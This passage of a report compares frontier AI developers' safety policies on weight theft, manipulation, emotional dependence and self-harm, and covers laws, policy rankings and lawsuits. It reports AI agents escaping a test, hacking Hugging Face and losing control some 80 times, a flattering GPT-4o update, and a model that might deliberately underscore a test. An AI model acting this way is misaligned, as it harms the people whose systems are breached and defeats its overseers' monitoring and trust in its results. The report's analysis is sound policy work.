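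The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach but did not tell the public. The case shows that an attacker can take valuable information without getting the model weights, and that outsiders may not learn of the theft until much later.

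The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that security is good. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Such intruders often stay hidden for years, so a developer whose weights have been stolen may honestly report that they haven't been.

There is also little public information about everyday practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though this is becoming less common. Any company that allowed this would fail one of the basic measures for SL2. But the speaker doesn't name a company, and the remark may be out of date.

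Anthropic publishes progress reports as well as promises, but it assesses its own progress. One of its goals was to build a small-scale version of a research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical protection. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase from May to September and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October, it announced that it had "broadly achieved" the goal and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also disclosed that it had not focused on the physical controls, so an outside examiner might have called the goal partly met.

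The same update shows what better evidence could look like. Anthropic tested an automated system for finding jailbreaks against the best entries from people in its bug bounty programme, and reported that the system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic has published no comparable result for attempts to steal model weights. Companies already hire experts to attack their systems, so a developer could run such a test and publish how far the attackers got without revealing their methods.

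Outside reviews don't yet fill this gap. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its defences work. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally only if the report contains significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Four outside groups assess OpenAI's models, but the terms of their access determine whether they can test the company's protection against theft.

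A reviewer would have trouble certifying the highest security level because the standards for it are still new. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write requirements for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. For lower levels, a reviewer could already check many measures, such as whether any laptop holds a copy of the weights or whether one employee can export them alone. None of the seven companies promises in its safety policy to publish the results of such checks.

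## Manipulation, emotional dependence and other social harms

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its safety policy tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy. Neither policy has a threshold for emotional dependence, self-harm or risks to children. Both companies deal with these in other documents, and some legislators have written binding rules about them.

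### Two opposite decisions on manipulation

OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked categories in its first framework, in December 2023. It rated a model High if the model could be as persuasive as people who have changed public opinion across a country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that was still rated High for persuasion after safeguards.

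Version 2 has no persuasion category. OpenAI said the framework focuses on risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which of its five tests persuasion fails, though the reference to severe harm suggests that the main problem was the size of the harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the new version, objects that persuasion was not even made a Research Category, and says that including it was one of the best features of the original.

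OpenAI now relies instead on its Model Spec, campaigning rules and misuse investigations, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). None of these limits how persuasive a model may become. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing rules, and that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

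Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind needs an internally reviewed safety case before it releases a model that reaches the threshold.

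The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Some security experts might want more protection against theft for a dangerous model, but the company argues that manipulation does its harm slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI made a similar point about speed in its criteria for leaving risks out. The two companies therefore partly agree about the nature of the danger, but disagree about whether a safety policy should cover harms that develop slowly.

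The earlier warning levels in version 3.1 don't cover manipulation, so a model moderately good at manipulating people would trigger nothing until it came close to the severe level.

The other developers mostly leave manipulation out of their voluntary policies. NVIDIA lists persuasion and manipulation as a hazard but sets no threshold. Anthropic covers manipulation only in its compliance framework. OpenAI also covers it in its compliance framework, but is still working out how to assess it. METR's December 2025 comparison lists no manipulation category for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI.

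### How persuasive the models are

The best evidence on the subject came out after both decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, published a first version in June and later added a follow-up survey from September.

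In the main experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

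The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten positions themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The models still did better than every group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | Further shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
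| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which was not statistically significant. The AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

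The AI's advantage over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers held the AI to roughly human message length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restricted AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the conditions, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants were almost unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. So the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can deliver, true or false. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims directly, and the slower AI also differed from the normal one in other ways.

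A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either a model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the model increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

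The result has other limits. The participants were volunteers from an online survey panel who were paid to keep talking, and many would have left the chat in ordinary life. The human persuaders were strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of the people tested. The conversations were in writing, which suits a language model. But the result is hard to dispute as a comparison of a model with a skilled stranger in a text chat.

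### Whether this crosses Google DeepMind's threshold

The experiments meet some parts of the threshold. The AI's advantage held for all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, which is a fair reading of "systematically", and the change happened over the course of a conversation. Whether it happened "substantially" is more doubtful. A shift of 13 points in a quarter of an hour is large, and 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, but a shift of two points most of a year later is small.

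Which of these numbers matters depends on the decision someone wants to influence. If a party's chatbot talked to voters in the week before an election, it wouldn't matter much if they changed their minds back by the following summer. If the aim was to turn people against vaccines permanently, the smaller number would be the better guide.

The experiments don't show that the models met the other parts of the threshold. The threshold doesn't specify the "high stakes contexts", but a £1 donation or an opinion given in a survey is probably not one of them. The experiments also didn't measure harm. The models were told to persuade by giving information, and someone who changes their mind because of accurate facts hasn't been manipulated in any ordinary sense. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger when the claims are false, and false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

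On this evidence alone, Google DeepMind could reasonably say that none of the tested models had reached its threshold. But better experiments of the same kind may never settle whether a model has reached it. Researchers can't ethically try to swing a real election, so someone will always have to estimate how a shift in survey answers would lead to severe harm. That estimate depends on how many people talk to the model, for how long, and what they hear from everyone else.

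Google DeepMind has begun working on how to measure manipulation. It told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described a study with three groups, in which one had no AI, one talked to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one talked to a model without that steering. The researchers looked at both the model's propensity to manipulate and its success. Propensity matters because a persuasive model that rarely uses deceptive tactics unless told to poses a different problem from one that uses them unprompted.

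Google DeepMind could still release a model that crossed the threshold. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do, and it counts in favour of release if a rival model is equally capable and has weak safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage with models from four companies, so Google DeepMind could argue that one more persuasive model adds little risk.

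The experiments weaken any claim by OpenAI that persuasion can't be measured, because a team with a modest budget measured it in thousands of conversations. They also give some support to the view that the harm is neither sudden nor permanent. But under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to rate a model that beats world champion debaters as High. It could have decided not to, on the grounds that persuading someone in a private chat is far from changing opinion across a country. Now that OpenAI has dropped the persuasion category, it no longer has to make that decision before a release.

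### Emotional dependence, self-harm and children

Manipulation at least has a threshold at one company. For emotional dependence, a reader has to look at several other kinds of document.

Behaviour specifications describe how a developer's models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec now includes care as well as human agency among its values, but thezvi notes that OpenAI removed older passages about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI regarded as guidance on style, and thinks this was a mistake. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Developers use these specifications in training, so they can influence every conversation, but a model that falls short of them can still go on sale.

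Developers set out who may use a product in their usage policies and terms of service. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be adults. OpenAI allows teenagers aged 13 and over with a parent's permission, and in September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents link their account to their child's. Google DeepMind says only that Google's wider responsibility and safety practices address risks that Google DeepMind's framework doesn't cover.

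Some rules of this kind are not public. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on chatbot behaviour had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity, called the examples mistaken and removed them. Meta's published safety policy did not mention such a rule or require the company to test for its effects.

System cards report the results of tests on new models. OpenAI already tested how its models respond to users who mention suicide or self-harm when it announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million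 weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in each group. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some, so the figure measures how many people depend on good answers rather than how many came to harm.

A developer can also identify a danger in a system card more than a year before deciding to include it in its standard tests. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI described emotional reliance as a possible effect, reported that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, and proposed further study. Its Preparedness Framework at the time had no category for emotional reliance, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o no higher than Medium in any of the existing categories.

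In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because other tests and early user reactions looked good. It had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release. OpenAI then promised to consider blocking future launches over problems of behaviour, including personality and reliability. This is close to a safety policy commitment, but OpenAI made it in a blog post, less than three weeks after publishing a framework that had no category for such problems.

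In a safety policy, a company could, for example, commit to running a four-week trial before each major release, and to delaying the release if heavy users of the new model saw their friends much less than heavy users of the old one. It would have to specify the measure, the limit and the consequence in advance. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab already ran a similar trial in 2025 with nearly 1,000 people, and found that those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

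A company could reasonably object to a strict threshold for dependence, because four weeks is a long time when new models come out every month or two, and dependence may take a year to develop. The objection is less convincing for self-harm, where testers can read a model's replies and judge straight away whether they were dangerous.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened.

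Seven more lawsuits followed in California's state courts in November. Four concern people who died by suicide, and in the other three, users claim that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people engaged and shortened its safety testing to release it before a Google product.

OpenAI denies liability for Raine's death. In its answer to the family's complaint, it argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, which forbid use by minors without a parent's consent and any use for self-harm. It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years beforehand, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. After the November cases, the company said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. It had acknowledged in August that its safeguards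 can become less reliable in long conversations.

These are the two sides' claims, and it is very hard to establish what caused each death. But the cases center on decisions that a safety policy normally governs: how long to test a model, which results should delay its release, and what to do when a safeguard weakens in use. The families say OpenAI made these decisions badly, but it could face every one of these allegations even if it had fully followed its Preparedness Framework.

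### Discrimination, jobs and the concentration of power

NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination as a risk but set no threshold for it, and OpenAI's framework mentions bias only as something the company continues to study. Neither approach requires a company to delay a model.

None of the twelve policies covers job losses. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish research on how people use AI at work, which helps governments see what is happening but commits neither company to anything. Leaving out job losses is easier to defend than the other omissions, because no change to a single model would prevent them, and if a company held back a useful product to protect jobs, customers would probably buy a competitor's.

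Several developers address concentration of power, though mostly as an aspiration. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* mentions "structural risks" from models that automate AI research. It does require strong security and a safety case for such models, but these measures mainly keep the model away from outsiders and under the company's control, and do little to limit the company's own power.

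Hackenburg and colleagues describe how persuasive AI could add to that power. Wealthy campaigns and governments could buy more access to it than their opponents. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could influence a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. OpenAI addresses manipulation mainly by monitoring customers after release, which would not reveal a bias that OpenAI itself had built into a model. The researchers also see a possible benefit, since cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with large ones.

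### What the law requires

The EU has two rules on manipulation, which apply at different stages. One is in the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk of the model. The Code emphasizes influence that builds over several turns of conversation and influence that people don't notice. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit this description well, so a signatory would have trouble ignoring their results even if its voluntary policy doesn't mention persuasion.

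Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The provider need not have intended the distortion. The ban doesn't cover ordinary persuasion, such as a chatbot winning someone over with accurate facts, however effective it is.

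California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that serve only for things like customer service, so it probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. An operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise;
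- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. They can't sue under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce.

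Some of these duties may protect users less than they appear to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. A notice prevents users from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but a lonely user may depend on it even knowing that it is a machine.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, deal with dependence more directly. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 proposed to forbid providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use the services for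 emotional companionship. To comply, a provider has to analyse its users' feelings closely, which seriously intrudes on their privacy, and a company that can detect emotional weakness could also exploit it.

Suppose an adult talks to a chatbot for four hours every evening, gradually stops seeing her friends, and never mentions self-harm. Under the Chinese draft, the provider would have to remind her to stop and respond to signs of dependence. SB 243 would require little more than a notice, because its regular reminders are for minors. Article 5 would probably not apply unless the provider had used a manipulative technique or exploited one of the listed vulnerabilities, and loneliness is not clearly among them. A developer that follows the Code would have to consider whether such cases together pose a systemic risk to public mental health, while SB 53 would require no action.

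| Text | Manipulation | Emotional dependence and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Code of Practice | Signatories must assess it for models with systemic risk | Mental health is an example of a further risk to consider |
| EU: AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Covered only if the system manipulates users or exploits a listed vulnerability |
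| California: SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Procedure for self-harm; break reminders for minors |
| China: rules on human-like services, as drafted in December 2025 | Bans emotional manipulation | Duty to intervene; reminders after two hours; human takeover in a crisis |
| California: SB 53 | No category | No category |

California's legislators passed SB 53 to address catastrophes and SB 243 to address chatbots in the same session, much as OpenAI and Anthropic separate their safety policies from their other documents. The division seems reasonable, since an engineered epidemic and a teenager's attachment to a chatbot call for different tests and different experts. But California imposes legal duties for both kinds of harm. Under SB 243, a chatbot operator must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, whereas a developer would not violate its safety policy if its new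 model handled such users worse than the last one.

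## Whether written coverage binds developers

Naming a danger in a safety policy sometimes changes what a company does. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities after concluding that the model had crossed a threshold in its policy. But companies also act on dangers they haven't listed. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although its voluntary policy had no cyber threshold, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour for which its policy sets no limit. A company can also loosen or delete a promise about a danger it has listed. Listing a danger therefore matters only as much as the promise attached to it, and outsiders can rely on that promise only if they can tell when the company breaks it.

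### Learning tools or promises

One view is that a safety policy exists mainly for the company's own staff. It tells them which tests to run, who should see the results and when to prepare stronger safeguards, and they revise it as they learn. Such a policy needs room for judgement, because a rule that looks sensible when written can work badly a year later. A company that had promised in early 2025 to withhold any model scoring above 80% on a written biology test might soon have withheld one that was little help to a beginner in a laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices failed at the lab work even with models that did well on biology questions. The same rule would have cleared a dangerous model that recognised the test and deliberately scored below 80%.

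The other view is that a policy is a promise to people outside the company, who may be affected by its decisions. They need to be able to predict what the company will do and check afterwards whether it followed the policy. California's SB 53 treats policies this way by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

It is hard to write a commitment that outsiders can hold a company to and that still lets its staff respond sensibly to surprises. A company that says it "may pause training if risks become too high" gives its staff that freedom, but nothing it does would break the commitment. If it instead promises to pause whenever a model passes a particular test, outsiders can hold it to that, but it may have to pause for a bad reason. A company can partly avoid the problem by making a firm rule and publishing its reasons each time it changes or overrides the rule.

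### What SaferAI found in twelve policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed study of how firm the promises are. It scores the twelve published policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

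Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve policies on every criterion. This was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the policy | What SaferAI looks for | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, a search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
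| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and how it measures risk | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. Yet the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

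The low ceiling for risk analysis points to a different problem. No company has much for the others to copy. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tend to write that a risk must not be "severe" or must stay "acceptable", without defining either term. SaferAI would prefer a pair of measurable conditions, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. For example, a developer could promise that if a model lets novices complete half of a set of laboratory tasks, its filters must stop 99% of attempts to get that help. The developer would also have to explain why 99% is enough, and pause if it couldn't reach that figure.

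Most companies scored close to zero on promises to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet, because their policies concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. SaferAI also found that companies don't explain most of their exclusions, so a reader often can't tell whether a company considered a missing danger and rejected it or never thought of it. Where companies do list loss of control, they mostly describe open research directions instead of safeguards, so outsiders can see that the company is worried but have nothing to check.

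SaferAI concludes that current policies may work better for learning inside the company than for holding it to account. That seems right for most of the twelve, but the scores measure only what the documents contain. A company could raise its score by writing more clearly without changing its practices, and one with excellent safeguards but a short policy would score badly. SaferAI acknowledges this, and also that its scoring involves subjective judgement and assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. It also accepts that low scores may be natural in a field without the decades of practice behind aviation and nuclear power.

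The study is also out of date for Anthropic, its highest scorer, which rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the study came out. SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy, so it had an interest in G42's result, although G42 did not come first.

### Why another ranking looks different

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do as well as what they write. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index's summer edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, gathered up to June 3, 2026 and sorted into 37 indicators. They graded each company in six domains, only one of which concerns safety policies.

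| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

SaferAI's study covers only five of these companies, because the others had not published a policy. Both rankings put Anthropic first, but the index's B- sounds much better than SaferAI's 34%. The four policy indicators in the index have nearly the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, so the difference comes mainly from the method. SaferAI adds up points for 65 specific practices, and a company gets nothing for a practice it doesn't mention. The institute's experts read the evidence and decide how much each part should count.

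xAI and Z.ai best show the difference between what a company writes and what it does. xAI has a published policy and got the better grade for it, but Z.ai, which has no published framework according to the index, did better overall. Much of Z.ai's rating reflects Chinese regulation, as the Future of Life Institute points out, so it isn't strong evidence of the company's own caution. xAI failed the current harms domain, which includes how companies respond to major incidents. The sexual images that Grok made of real people probably counted against it. The index also calls xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release.

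The index keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, didn't return the institute's survey, and some of their practices may have gone unnoticed. The evidence also ends five weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers, but none of the six indicators in that domain measures whether a company can run a dangerous test safely.

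### Wording that leaves room

Most of the policies in SaferAI's study use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Others promise to develop a safeguard later without describing it, so nobody can judge in advance whether it will be good enough. Meta's 2025 promise to protect its most dangerous models as far as was "commercially practicable" was also impossible for outsiders to judge in advance, because only Meta could say what was practicable.

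It also matters who makes the final decision, because a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the people under most pressure to release a product can set the result aside without telling anyone. SaferAI found it unclear in many policies who could approve or veto a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the evidence on a model. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Still, there is a case for leaving the decision with the chief executive, who answers for the whole company, and an internal committee can be wrong too.

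Some policies also make safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

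The reasoning behind this clause is that strict safeguards achieve less when an attacker can use another model. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a weapon, OpenAI may inconvenience thousands of biologists without stopping the attacker. But the conditions could allow large reductions in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60% and still have the stronger safeguards. Whether it met the other main condition would depend on its own estimate of how much risk the change added. A third company with a similar clause could then compare itself with either of them. SaferAI warns that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards in this way.

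The requirement to announce the change is the most useful part of OpenAI's clause, because a regulator or journalist could then ask what the rival had released and why OpenAI thought the extra risk was small. By contrast, when Google DeepMind treats a rival's weak safeguards as a reason for a release, outsiders may never learn how much that affected the decision.

Anthropic had a similar clause before 2026. Version 2.2 of its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The 2026 rewrite went further by no longer making the higher standard the starting point.

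### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original pledge to pause if its protections weren't ready in time. It still promises a delay at its threshold for automated research, but only if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's defence, as with its security promises, is that less careful rivals would carry on without it. If it stopped for six months, the public would still face equally dangerous models, and Anthropic would have less influence on research and legislation when it resumed. A company that no longer believes it would keep a promise should arguably withdraw it rather than falsely reassure the public.

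However, every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none will pause. A pledge to pause also requires almost no sacrifice while models are far from the threshold. It becomes valuable only once they get close and rivals are competing hard, which is when Anthropic's new condition is least likely to be met. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a clear lead. The defence supports making a pause depend on some conditions, but it doesn't rule out committing to a firm minimum, such as the level of safety staffing GovAI suggested.

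The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. Members of its panel called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety policies generally. The institute asks Anthropic to restore its pledge.

Still, outsiders could see what Anthropic had given up, because it publishes a record of its policy changes and the reasons for them. SaferAI complains that without such a record, observers can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a retreat. Critics could quote Anthropic's old promise when objecting to the new policy. A company that had only ever said it "may" pause would have had no promise to withdraw, so it would have attracted much less criticism even though its commitment was weaker.

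### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes it as the first suit by a state specifically over these cyberattacks. Florida had already tried to hold OpenAI legally responsible for its safety claims in June, when it also sued Sam Altman and accused both of concealing serious risks from ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over the chatbot's effects on its users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

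California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. The caption of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. SB 53 could still play a part, because a plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on the breach of another law.

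The older laws also fit the facts better. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, and the July attack was far too small to count as one. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require a catastrophe, so Bonta can use it to argue that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests its models.

In the introduction to the complaint, Bonta points to OpenAI's statements that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in research environments secure enough to prevent them from breaking out and causing damage. OpenAI had also assured the public that it kept the tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

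None of these statements concerns which risks OpenAI's policy lists. Cybersecurity had been a Tracked Category for years, and the Attorney General of California supports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" by noting that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company that names a risk therefore creates evidence that it knew about it.

OpenAI rejects the accusation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem all the big developers have found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI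 denies this and says it briefed his office several times.

Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar problems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But this doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were false. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A better defence might be that a developer has to remove some safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is. That explains why the test model refused fewer requests, but not why nobody was watching it, since testers can monitor a model and still see what it can do.

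The number of incidents is also in dispute. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta calls the Hugging Face incident "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one, while the state cites a June case in which an agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

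California wants the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it obtained through unfair competition. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, its business arm. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the defendants would together pay $400,000, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had relied on a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. Total penalties under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation, could be larger or smaller than either figure, depending on what a court counted.

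A court order could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. He also expects discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, to produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public. When IBTimes UK reported on the suit in November, no court had ruled on either claim.

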